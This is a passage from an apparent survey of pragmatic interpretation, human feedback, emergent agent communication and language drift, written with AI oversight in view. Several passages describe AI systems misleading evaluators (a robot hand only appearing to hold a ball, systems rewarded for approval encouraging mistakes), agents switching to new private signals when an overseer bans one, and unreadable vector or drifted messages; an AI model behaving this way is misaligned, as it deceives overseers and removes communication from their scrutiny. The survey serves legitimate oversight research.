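The pragmatic listener favors the square because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle". With a more careful speaker (α = 4), the probability of the square rises to 0.89. Prior expectations can outweigh this inference. If the pragmatic listener expects the blue circle half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, then on hearing "blue" at α = 1 it assigns the circle a probability of 0.57.

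The inference also depends on the speaker's vocabulary. If the speaker doesn't know the word "circle", "blue" is the only true thing they can say about the blue circle, and a listener who knows this should give the circle a probability of two thirds. A listener who wrongly assumes that the speaker knows the word will still favour the square. The literal listener gives the circle a probability of one half in both cases.

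### A communication prior

The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes using this kind of reasoning to make an AI system do what people mean instead of what they literally say. In *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy*, he defines a communication prior as the assumption that someone chose their words to communicate.

In Wentworth's example, Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and wants Bob to learn which. She can send only "My object is round", "My object is red" or "This is not a pipe". Taken literally, the first message identifies the circle, the second leaves the triangle and the circle equally likely, and the third leaves all three equally likely. Bob assumes that Alice picked the message that would give her object the highest probability under the literal reading. She would have said "round" for the circle, so "red" must mean the triangle. She would have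 said "round" or "red" for either red object, so "This is not a pipe" must mean the blue square.

Bob can repeat the argument, each time assuming that Alice was choosing with his latest interpretation in mind:

Pₖ₊₁(X | "M") ∝ P("M" maximises Pₖ(X | "M") | X) × P₀(X | "M").

Here *X* is the object, "M" is the message and P₀ is the literal reading. In this game, the second round changes nothing.

Wentworth points out that more than one code would work, as in Lewis's signalling game, even if every message has to be literally true. In the example of the blue and green shapes, four codes use only true words and give each object its own word. In two of them "blue" means the blue square, and in another it means the blue circle. A player arrives at one interpretation by starting from the literal reading, which works only if the other player starts there too.

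People don't reason like Alice, so Wentworth would replace her with a rough model of how humans choose their words. The AI system could treat its own source code as a message and ask what the programmers meant by it. If the initial code and the model of the human were close enough to correct, the system could repair the remaining errors. Wentworth calls the set of good enough starting points a "basin of convergence" and hopes that toy models will show how large it is and which errors it allows. The proposal does not supply a good enough starting point, and Wentworth says it solves "basically none of the core problems of alignment".

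Commenters on the proposal challenge it on this weakness. One says that the technique is already common at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, and that the hard part is still ensuring that a model of communicating humans leads to the right conclusions about what they want. People are irrational, and no single model of them deserves complete confidence. Another objection is that learning desired behaviour directly would take far more data than learning a reward function, because there are many more possible behaviours. One reply is that an early message could tell the system that the desired behaviour roughly maximises some reward. The discussion also raises a trade-off. A system that treats everything as open to reinterpretation can correct deeper mistakes, but it has no fixed assumptions to fall back on if it starts outside the basin.

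### Literal and pedagogic humans

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) tests whether a robot should assume that people are trying to teach it. The paper compares two kinds of human and two kinds of robot. A literal human pursues an objective, and a literal robot assumes that people are literal. A pedagogic human chooses actions that will teach the literal robot the objective, and a pedagogic robot assumes that people are pedagogic.

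In one example, a robot watches someone walk and tries to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal human is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If it isn't, both take the pavement. If the two possibilities are equally likely at the start and the person takes the pavement, a robot that assumes the human is literal concludes that there is a one in three chance that the grass is allowed. A robot that assumes the human is pedagogic concludes that it is certainly forbidden, and will be wrong a third of the time if the person was not trying to teach anything.

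Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general. Let H₀ and R₀ be the literal human and robot, H₁ and R₁ the pedagogic ones, and *U* the payoff that human and robot share. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first inequality holds because R₁ is by definition the best response to H₁. The second holds because H₁ does at least as well as H₀ when paired with R₀. The third holds because R₀ is the best response to H₀. So taking a teacher literally is never worse than mistaking a literal person for a teacher. The theorem doesn't give the size of the difference, and it assumes that the robot responds perfectly to each model of the human.

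They also tested the robots on demonstrations from an earlier experiment with 60 people recruited online. Each person moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points, crossing tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own score. Others also earned money for the points a learner would later score after watching them, so they had a reason to teach.

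As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach. But when both robots watched people who were trying to teach, the literal robot inferred the rewards slightly more accurately, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot was expected to do better in that case, and it did in simulations where the humans followed the pedagogic model exactly.

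Part of the explanation is that people vary. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of participants in the literal group, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70 per cent of those in the teaching group. Simulating that mixture reduced the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90 per cent and hardly affected the literal robot. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at that accuracy, so real people must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan could not identify.

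Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people better did not help. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that such a model can even make a learner's inferences worse. Their example has two possible objectives, three possible signals and nine observations. Model A makes the observed signals four times as probable as model B does, but model B is better at recovering objectives. The difference comes from one ambiguous signal, which comes from the second objective two times out of three. Given this signal, model A gives the two objectives equal odds, while model B gives the correct odds of two to one. A developer who tests models of the human only by how well they predict feedback could therefore choose the one that is worse at inferring objectives.

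Milli and Dragan suggest making robots that are easier for people to teach, instead of robots that assume more about their teachers. Their evidence shows that the extra assumptions behind a more sophisticated interpretation need justification. But it comes from small grids and one particular model of teaching, so it doesn't show that literal interpretation is always best. Wentworth's paradoxical message about the pipe, for example, would be useless to a literal listener.

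### Feedback from people with false beliefs

A person may also be wrong about what they are judging. In an early experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind researchers, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but from the camera's angle it seemed to be holding it, and the evaluators approved. In AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), a podcast interview, the researcher Scott Emmons gives a domestic example: as a child told to clean the house, he could sweep the dirt under the furniture. (A system trained to win approval may have reason to encourage such mistakes.)

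In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Lang and Forré propose interpreting feedback as a judgment of what the person believed had happened. If evaluators thought a robot hand was holding a ball, their approval is good evidence that they want it to hold the ball. An earlier paper by Lang and others, *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), modelled a belief as a probability for every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré consider this unrealistic and assume instead that people think in terms of a limited number of features.

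Let λᵢ(ξ) be how strongly feature *i* is really present in behaviour ξ, εᵢ(*o*) how strongly the person believes it to be present after seeing observation *o*, and Rᵢ how much they value it. Then

true value of ξ = Σ λᵢ(ξ) Rᵢ, and rating of *o* = Σ εᵢ(o) Rᵢ.

If the learner knows λ and ε, each rating gives it one equation for the unknown values R. The following example, with made-up ratings, simplifies one from Lang and Forré in which an evaluator overlooks a security vulnerability in code.

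| Code | Features it has | Features the evaluator believes it has | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | valid, simple | valid, simple | 3 |
| B | valid, vulnerable | valid | 2 |
| C | valid, vulnerable | valid, vulnerable | −8 |

From A and B alone, the learner can infer that validity is worth 2 and simplicity 1. It learns nothing about the value of vulnerabilities, because the evaluator never believed there was one. A reward function that rewards vulnerabilities fits the ratings as well as one that penalises them. Once C is added, a vulnerability must be worth −10. The learner can then correct the value of B from 2 to −8, although the evaluator still hasn't noticed anything wrong with B. A learner that ignored the evaluator's beliefs would have two pieces of code with the same features and very different ratings, and would probably treat the difference as noise.

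In general, the learner can recover what the person wants if the true features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the features that the person believed to be present in the observations. Otherwise some ambiguity may remain. Lang and Forré write it as

Amb = Λ(ker(E) ∩ V).

*V* contains the values that the learner considers possible, and ker(E) contains every change to those values that would leave all the ratings unchanged. Λ maps such a change to its effect on the true value of behaviour. The ambiguity is zero when no change that leaves the ratings the same affects the true value of any behaviour. Prior knowledge can reduce the ambiguity by shrinking *V*. In another example, Lang and Forré can infer a child's taste in stories without testing her reaction to scary ones, because they assume that children who like scariness dislike moral lessons to the same degree.

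All of this requires knowing what the evaluator believed, which the ratings alone don't reveal. The evaluator might have approved of B because they missed the vulnerability, or because they saw it and didn't mind. Lang and Forré relax the requirement by allowing a broader model that can represent everything the true model of the evaluator's values and beliefs can. If the broader model leaves no ambiguity, it leads to the same answer as the true one. They suggest that the internal representations of large AI models might supply such a model, but have not tested this. A broader model also leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so the learner may need more varied examples to resolve it.

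### Protocols that people and machines learn together

In the work so far, the machine interprets a person's signals but gives the person little help in choosing them. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) studied what happens when the machine also explains itself. In the study, 135 people played a game in which three robot scouts cross an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles. The scouts can save time, investigate bombs, explore or collect resources, but only the player knows how important each goal is. In each round, every scout proposes a route and the player accepts or rejects it.

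The scouts used a learning method that resembles the pragmatic listener. It assumed that players tend to accept proposals that fit their goals and that they choose the combination of answers that would best correct the scouts' current estimate. Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned 45 players to each of three groups. The first group saw only the proposals, the second also saw a one-sentence reason for each, and the third saw a fuller account of each proposal's costs and benefits and of how the scouts' estimates were changing.

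Kendall's rank correlation measures agreement between two rankings, and is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between the scouts' estimates and the true importance of the goals was 0.2 with proposals alone, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones. If there are no ties, the scouts put 60, 70 and 75 per cent of pairs of goals in the right order. The difference between brief and full explanations was not significant. Since the scouts learned in the same way in all three groups, the improvement must have come from players giving more useful answers once they knew what the scouts were trying to do.

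Players also estimated what the scouts currently thought was important. Those who saw only proposals got no better at this during the game, while those who saw full explanations did best. But they did not give significantly better feedback, perhaps because three accept-or-reject answers can carry at most 3 bits per round. The groups also did not differ in how much they trusted the scouts, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination. Trust was therefore a poor indicator of whether players and scouts understood each other. The scouts used the same learning method in every group, so the experiment doesn't show whether assuming that players were teaching was a good choice.

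Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, start with even less. Their interface has to turn a person's signals into actions without knowing the task, having any examples of correct translations or receiving any ratings. It adjusts itself to maximise the mutual information between the person's command *x* and the change from one state *s* to the next, *s*′:

I(x; (s, s′)) = I(s; x) + I(x; s′ | s).

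The last term measures how much the command influences what happens next. That alone isn't enough, because a scrambled keyboard gives a typist as much potential influence as an ordinary one. The other term measures how closely the person's commands depend on the situation. Reddy and colleagues assume that people give more erratic commands when an interface confuses them, so a high score should indicate an interface people find natural.

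To check this, the researchers computed the score on 540,000 time steps of data from earlier studies, in which people typed by eye gaze, controlled a simulated robot arm or played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The average rank correlation between the score and success at the task was 0.43. In one Lunar Lander dataset, the correlation was at first strongly negative, because the software prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands. It became positive when the researchers measured the commands' influence on the end of the game instead of the next moment. Choosing how far ahead to measure requires knowing something about what the person wants, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

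They then let the interface learn from scratch. One author controlled Lunar Lander with hand gestures, and after 200 games could usually avoid crashing and occasionally land. In a larger test, 12 people used a mouse to move a cursor to a target while the interface rotated their movements by an unknown angle. It kept each angle for ten attempts, computed the score and tried another, up to 30 times. In under 30 minutes it found angles that let people reach the target much faster than random ones did. Participants agreed more strongly that the system had improved over time (5.8 out of 7, against 3.3 for random interfaces), but their ratings of how much in control they felt did not differ significantly.

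The interface tended to settle on either no rotation, so that the cursor followed the mouse, or a rotation of 180 degrees, so that the cursor went the opposite way. People found both easy to learn, and the score did not reliably favour the ordinary one. Someone who had practised with the reversed mouse could steer it well, but a new user who moved the mouse towards the target would send the cursor away from it.

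## Codes that artificial agents invent

Research on emergent communication studies the codes that neural networks develop to communicate with each other, where human habits have little influence. Two networks, usually called agents, are rewarded for succeeding at a task together and can exchange symbols that mean nothing at the start. The classic experiments date from 2017 to 2021 and used small networks that had never learned a human language. Their results show which features of human language a reward for joint success can produce by itself, but they don't describe how today's language models write, because those models start from English.

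### One round of a referential game

Most of these experiments use a version of Lewis's signalling game called a referential game. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, describe an influential version that uses photographs of about 500 kinds of object. A round goes as follows:

1. The sender sees two photographs, say of a dog and a car, and learns that the car is the target.
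2. It sends one symbol from a fixed set.
3. The receiver sees the symbol and both photographs, in random order, and picks one.
4. Both agents get a reward if it picks the car.
5. The training procedure adjusts both networks to make rewarded choices more likely.

As in the models that Skyrms studied, early accidents influence which code emerges. If the receiver happens to guess correctly after seeing symbol 37, both agents become more likely to connect 37 with some feature of that picture. They are rewarded even if this feature has nothing to do with cars.

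The wrong candidates are called distractors. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) compares them to the wrong answers in a multiple-choice question. Distractors determine which distinctions the code has to make. Suppose there are 16 objects, one for each combination of four colours and four shapes, and the sender has a symbol for each colour but none for shapes. If the distractor always differs from the target in colour, this code never fails. If the distractor is chosen at random from the other 15 objects, it has the target's colour three times in 15. The receiver must then guess, so the pair succeeds 90 per cent of the time overall. If all 15 other objects are distractors, success falls to 25 per cent. Agents that train with one random distractor therefore have little to gain from mentioning shape.

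Lazaridou and Baroni point out that two symbols might be enough for the photograph game if the sender can see the distractor and the agents compare something like the brightness of the two pictures. Choosing distractors more carefully can help. *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) describes a 2018 experiment that drew them from objects that tend to occur alongside the target. The agents then did better than chance on new objects and gave similar objects similar messages, but their protocol was unstable when they had to work from raw pixels.

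### Agents that talk about noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, tested whether agents in the photograph game were naming kinds of object. They used 463 kinds and 100 symbols. In one version, the sender and receiver saw the same two photographs. In the other, they saw different photographs of the same two kinds, so the sender might see one beaver and the receiver another. The game's designers had hoped that using different photographs would force the agents to communicate about beavers in general.

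After training, Bouchacourt and Baroni also tested the agents on random noise. The table shows how often the receiver picked the target. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Trained on | Same photographs | Different photographs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The agents in Bouchacourt and Baroni's study succeeded even when the images were noise, so they can't have been relying on concepts such as "beaver" in those cases. When the researchers swapped which image in a noise pair was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed more than 99 per cent of the time. This suggests that the symbols described how the two images compared rather than what either one was.

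The agents also came to agree with each other about which pictures were alike. In the same-photograph game, the correlation between the sender's and the receiver's similarity judgements was 0.98, but the correlation with the image features they had started from was only 0.33. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the original features and −0.27 in the sender's representation. For a telephone and a cabin in a field, the similarity went from 0.02 to 0.94.

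An observer who recorded which symbol was used for each target might notice that one symbol often accompanied dogs and translate it as "dog". That translation could fail when the dog appeared next to a different distractor.

### When symbols combine

A code is compositional if the parts of a message have meanings of their own, as "red" and "square" do in "red square". Such a code can describe new combinations. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, studied when agents develop a compositional code.

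In Kottur and colleagues' game, an answerer sees an object with one of four colours, four shapes and four line styles, which makes 64 possible objects. A questioner can't see the object but has to name two of its attributes, such as colour and shape, and the answerer doesn't know which two. Each agent sends one symbol in each of two rounds, and then the questioner guesses. The researchers trained the agents on 80 per cent of the objects and tested them on the rest.

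| Symbols for questions | Symbols for answers | Answerer remembers the first round | Both attributes right on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | Under 40% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

All three pairs of agents made no errors on the objects they had trained on. When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and sent a two-symbol code for the whole object. A filled red triangle could be sent as symbol 14 followed by 31, or as 40 followed by 1. The agents had no agreed code for an object they hadn't trained on.

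The agents didn't use one symbol per attribute and one per value, although three question symbols and 12 answer symbols would have been enough to do so. The questioner conveyed both attributes with its first symbol, and the answerer's second symbol had no meaning apart from its first. The agents developed a compositional code only after the researchers cut the answer symbols to four and erased the answerer's memory between rounds. The questioner then used Y to ask for the shape and X to ask for the colour, and the answer 1 meant "triangle" after Y and "blue" after X.

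The test involved only about 13 new objects, so the percentages are rough. Still, the agents earned the same reward in all three settings, and the pair with the fewest symbols and the least memory had the most readable code. More symbols and memory let the agents succeed with codes that a person would find much harder to work out.

### Long messages for common things

In every human language studied, frequent words tend to be short. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, found the opposite in artificial agents. The sending agent had to identify one of 1,000 inputs, some far more common than others, using strings of up to 30 symbols. The alphabet had 40 symbols, including one that ended the message, so two symbols and the end mark were enough to give every input its own string. The agents identified more than 99 per cent of the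 inputs correctly but used an average of 29.4 symbols per message, and the most common inputs had the longest messages. The shortest possible code averages 2.29 symbols, and the corresponding figure for common English words is 3.68.

Chaabouni and colleagues traced the effect to the receiver. Even before training, receivers of this design respond more distinctly to long messages than to short ones, and nothing penalized the sender for length. People also prefer longer messages in experiments where length carries no penalty. Adding a penalty reduced the average length to 7.22 and gave common inputs shorter messages, but it also made training slower and less likely to succeed.

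Many of the long messages repeated one symbol over and over. Long messages did not contain more information than short ones, and their subjects were not unusual.

### Signalling and listening

In the tasks described so far, the agents could succeed only by communicating. In a more complicated task they might succeed for other reasons, so good results don't show that their messages matter. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two things an observer might mean by saying that agents communicate.

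An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if some message changes its behaviour. In symbols, a receiver listens if there is a message *m* and an observation *o* for which

‖π(o, m) − π(o, 0)‖ > 0,

where π(*o*, *m*) is its behaviour after observing *o* and receiving *m*, 0 is an empty message, and the bars measure the distance between the two behaviours.

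Lowe and colleagues found that an agent's messages can correlate with its actions even when the other agent never receives them. In their game, two agents exchange symbols and then each choose an action. Both can see a table that gives the payoff for every pair of actions, and the table changes each round. In the smallest version, with two actions each, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action was 0.202, which could suggest that the agents were announcing their plans. When the researchers replaced every message with a random symbol before it arrived, the figure was still 0.198.

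The correlation arose because the same internal layers produced the message and the action, so the message picked up traces of the action. When separate networks produced them, the mutual information fell to 0.028. The receivers had little use for the messages anyway, since the payoff table alone predicted the other agent's action about as well. In 89 per cent of the smallest games and 99.9 per cent of the largest, changing the message had almost no effect on the receiver.

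A receiver can also use messages that show no correlation with its actions. Suppose one agent always announces its action truthfully and the other chooses the best response. The best response depends on the payoff table, so over many random tables each response follows each announcement equally often. The mutual information between announcement and response is zero, although the receiver uses every message. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the situation fixed, changing the message and measuring what the receiver does. Cutting off the channel is a poorer test, because a network may fail on the unfamiliar input even if the messages carried no information.

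*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening, a test for whether a receiver is listening, "a relatively weak demand", since a single message with any effect on the receiver satisfies it. Even a receiver that acts on meaningless symbols passes.

Someone who intercepts messages between two AI systems could therefore use them to predict what the sender will do and still misunderstand how the agents use them. In the game with payoff tables, the messages would have helped an observer who couldn't see the table to predict the sender's next action, but the observer would have been wrong to think that the agents used them to coordinate.

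### Playing with strangers

One way to deal with private codes is to train agents that don't depend on them. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of cooperating with a partner the agent has never practiced with. Researchers usually test it with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. The ordinary alternative is self-play, in which agents play with the partner they trained with.

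*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game with ten levers to show how agents that coordinate well with their training partners can fail with strangers. Two players each pull one lever and get a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents trained together through self-play settle on one of the nine and get 1. When paired with an agent trained separately in the same way, they match about one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the better choice with a stranger because nothing distinguishes the other nine from one another.

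Other-play finds this choice by randomly relabelling one partner's world during training. If φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged and J is the expected score, the agents look for the pair of strategies π¹ and π² that maximises

E[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ],

averaged over all such relabellings. Shuffling the nine identical levers ruins any agreement about one of them but leaves the 0.9 lever where it was.

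Researchers usually test these methods on Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and must build five stacks, one of each colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. A player can use one of a few tokens to point out all of the partner's cards of one colour or one number. Partners can develop private meanings for these hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a "blue" hint that means "play your leftmost card".

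"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination tested agents on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Agents trained by self-play averaged 23.97 with their own training partners and 2.52 with agents from other training runs. In one mismatched pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second". Other-play, which randomly relabels the colours during training so that agents can't rely on arbitrary colour conventions, raised the average score between agents from different runs to 15.32. That score rose to 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which of their cards were playable.

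Hu and colleagues then had 20 members of a board game club play one game of Hanabi with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. The average score was 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Other-play did better in 15 of the 20 same-deck comparisons and worse in three. The trial was small, and the players knew the game but weren't experts.

Other-play removes only the conventions that a relabelling would disrupt, and someone has to supply the list of relabellings. In Hanabi, the list covers the colours. A convention in which every colour hint means "play your fifth card" survives because it treats all colours alike, and one of the agents had learned it. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), other-play agents tend to use number hints to mean "play this card". They do badly with a partner that uses colour hints for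 the same purpose.

Other-play also cannot help the operator who has the card of four symbols. All 24 codes are relabellings of one another, so an agent trained with other-play would treat the symbols as carrying no information. The method cannot identify which code is on the card.

### Acting as if past signals were random

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, take a more radical approach. An agent using this method assumes that everyone followed a fixed strategy π₀ up to now and will follow the new strategy π₁ from now on. It values a history *h* of the game at

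V(h) = E[ future score if everyone follows π₁ | h, assuming that π₀ produced h ].

If π₀ is completely random, the agent can't infer anything about a partner's intentions from the partner's choice of hint. It can still use what the rules guarantee, such as that a card the partner identifies as green is green. Hu and colleagues call this grounded information.

In a small example game, Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. They gain 10 points for a right guess and lose 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for 1 point. In self-play, each pair learns to use the light, but about half of them learn that "on" means dog and half that it means cat. When agents from different pairs play together, they therefore score +10 or −10 about equally often, for an average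 of zero. With off-belief learning, Bob assumes that the light is random, so Alice removes the barrier and they earn 5 points every time, with any partner.

The method can be repeated, with a level 2 agent interpreting past actions as if a level 1 agent had chosen them, and so on, much as the pragmatic listener builds on the literal one. Conventions return, but independent runs should add the same ones because each level has a single solution. The table gives average Hanabi scores, and its last column is for games with a program trained to imitate human players.

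| Method | Usual partner | Separately trained partner | Imitation of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The self-play agents had different network designs, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the others. Level 1 agents can score almost 21 without conventions. Level 4 agents do nearly as well with unfamiliar partners as with their usual ones, but they lose about seven points with the program that imitates human players, which is only a stand-in for real people.

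A single solution is guaranteed only if players act in turn, and in the pet game small training errors still made the higher levels diverge. Unlike people, the agents can't adjust to a partner during a game. A more basic limit for oversight is the method's reliance on some grounded information. The rules of Hanabi ensure that every hint is literally true, but no rule ensures this for an AI system's status report. An operator who treated the report as Bob treats the light would ignore it and inspect the job.

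### Measuring and decoding conventions

A low cross-play score shows that agents had private conventions, but not what they were. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) locates them by calculating how often each play in Hanabi should fail, given only the hints and the visible cards. The convention gap is this predicted failure rate minus the actual rate. It was 1.57 percentage points for level 1 off-belief learning agents, 21.68 for level 5 agents and 26.16 for human players on an online platform.

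The difference between people and level 5 agents was largest when a hint pointed to one card and the player then played another. After colour hints of this kind, the gap was 61.3 points for people and 13.7 for level 5 agents. The agents still had the higher average score. The figures don't describe casual players, because the platform's community teaches a published set of conventions. A partner who merely tends to point out playable cards would also produce a gap, so a gap doesn't prove that there is a convention.

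Fukushima and Puphal also stopped the agents from making plays that depended on particular conventions. Blocking one kind of play lowered their score only slightly, partly because the agents began to convey the same things in other situations. Blocking several kinds together lowered it by 1.84 points, while the losses from blocking each kind separately added up to 0.77. If an overseer bans one private signal between two agents, they may use another in its place.

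*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) describes a program that tries to extract a dictionary from the agents' messages. The program groups messages by a known attribute of the image, such as its first shape. Within each group, it looks for positions where the symbol never varies, then discards any position that is constant across all groups. The remaining symbols are candidate words for that attribute.

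In a game with drawings of two shapes, the program found that seven of the ten symbols in one code never changed. The other three could indicate, for example, that both shapes were filled, but not where one shape was relative to the other. The result is useful, but the receivers picked the right drawing only 24 per cent of the time with that code, and 36 per cent with the best one.

In a game with real photographs, the receivers were right about 95 per cent of the time, but the similarity between two messages had almost no relation to the number of attributes their photographs shared. The program still found between 12 and 25 rules for each sender. In one sender's code, a string of symbols corresponded to skateboarding, but its parts had no separate meaning. Vanderplaetse and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on attributes defined in advance. It would miss a code like the one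 for noise images, which is based on comparing properties that nobody thought to list. It also examines only what senders produce, so its rules are evidence of signalling but don't show whether receivers use the patterns.

### Exchanging vectors

Agents can send each other vectors, which are lists of numbers like the activations inside a network, instead of discrete symbols. Lazaridou and Baroni describe DIAL, an early system of this kind from 2016. During training, corrections pass from the receiver back through the channel to the sender, so the sender learns how each number in its message should change. With discrete symbols, each agent usually has only the reward to learn from. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that a continuous channel effectively turns the two agents into one large network and gives each access to the other's internal state.

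Developers can connect language-model agents in the same way, by feeding one model's activations into another instead of its text. The message is then a vector, a long list of numbers, which can preserve detail that words would lose. But an overseer can't read a vector at face value, because it has no ordinary meaning. The program that looks for constant symbols wouldn't work on it directly, since two vectors with the same meaning need not match in any position. The test for listening would still work, because an overseer could substitute another vector and measure how the receiver's behaviour changes. To learn what the vector meant, the overseer would need a translation into words, which a natural language autoencoder attempts to produce, and a way to check that translation.

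## Drift away from ordinary language

Unlike the agents that invented their own codes, which started with no language, today's language models start from English. Further training for some other goal can gradually move their language away from ordinary usage. Researchers call this language drift, and they measured it in small translation and captioning systems in 2019 and 2020. It now matters for the chain of thought because developers reward reasoning models mainly for their final answers.

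### Three kinds of drift

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) trained a speaker to describe one of two cartoon scenes so that a listener could pick it out. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, they distinguish three ways the speaker's English can go wrong.

Structural drift is a loss of fluency or grammar. One speaker wrote "it is camping camping" and went on repeating the last word. Semantic drift is a change in what the words refer to. Another speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree", apparently using "tree" for the ground. Pragmatic drift is a difference between the interpretation the speaker relies on and the one a person would give. "Mike has a hat" was fluent but true of both scenes, so a person could only guess which one the speaker meant. The listener that had trained with the speaker chose correctly.

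A program can check for the first two kinds of drift. An ordinary language model gives ungrammatical sentences a low probability, and a captioning model that sees the scene gives a low probability to sentences that don't fit it. Pragmatic drift shows up only when someone reads the message, so Lazaridou and colleagues measured it by how much better the trained listener understood the messages than people did.

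### Why a reward for success permits drift

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, joined two translation programs together. The first turned a French image caption into English, and the second turned that English into German. Both had already learned their own half of the job from human translations. The first program's reward for an English message was

R = log p_B(German | English message),

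where p_B is the probability that the second program gave to the correct German sentence. The correct English sentence doesn't appear in this formula. Any message that leads the second program to the right German is as good as any other, and the second program was learning at the same time, so it could adapt to whatever the first one sent.

The table shows the results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one.

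| Training | French to English | French to German, through English |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second program only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both, with the task reward alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with an image check | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, with a language-model check | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with both checks | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Training with the task reward alone cut the English score by more than half and raised the German score by eight points. Training only the second program raised the German score by six points without any drift.

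In one run, the first program began to write "punk" for "child". "Punk" appeared in 15 of the 35 development examples whose correct English contained "child", although nothing in the training data connected the two words. One message began "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the second program turned it into a perfect German sentence about a child sitting on a rock.

Such a swap could survive because the reward did not depend on whether the messages followed English usage. Nothing in training encouraged the first program to end its messages, and it tended to repeat one word, as the agents in the invented-code experiments did, until Lee and colleagues capped the length. Training also led it to use common words less often, possibly because they did little to help the second program tell one sentence from another.

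### What holds language in place

The simplest remedy is to add a reward for plausible English:

R = log p_B(German | English message) + β log p_LM(English message).

Here p_LM is the probability of the message under a separate language model, and β sets its weight. This term restores grammar but not meaning. Lee and colleagues give the example of a speaker that has to describe two elephants and a lion. Without constraints it might say "floopy globber", and with a language-model check it might say "democracy is a political system". Their trained program had a milder form of the problem. It learned to add quotation marks, which are common in language models' training text but rare in captions.

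Lee and colleagues also grounded the message in something outside the text, by adding a term for how well the English matched the photograph that the caption described. With both this check and the language-model check, the English score recovered to 23.65, or to 26.24 when the language model was trained on image captions. The program with only the language-model check wrote English to which a language model assigned slightly higher probability, but which was further from the correct translations. A fluency score would therefore have ranked the two programs in the wrong order.

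Both checks also improved the German. The unconstrained pair scored about two points higher than the pair whose English could not drift, and the pair with both checks scored more than three points above the unconstrained pair, perhaps because it had fewer possible codes to search through.

Another common remedy is a penalty for leaving the starting model. Training then maximises

E[R] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

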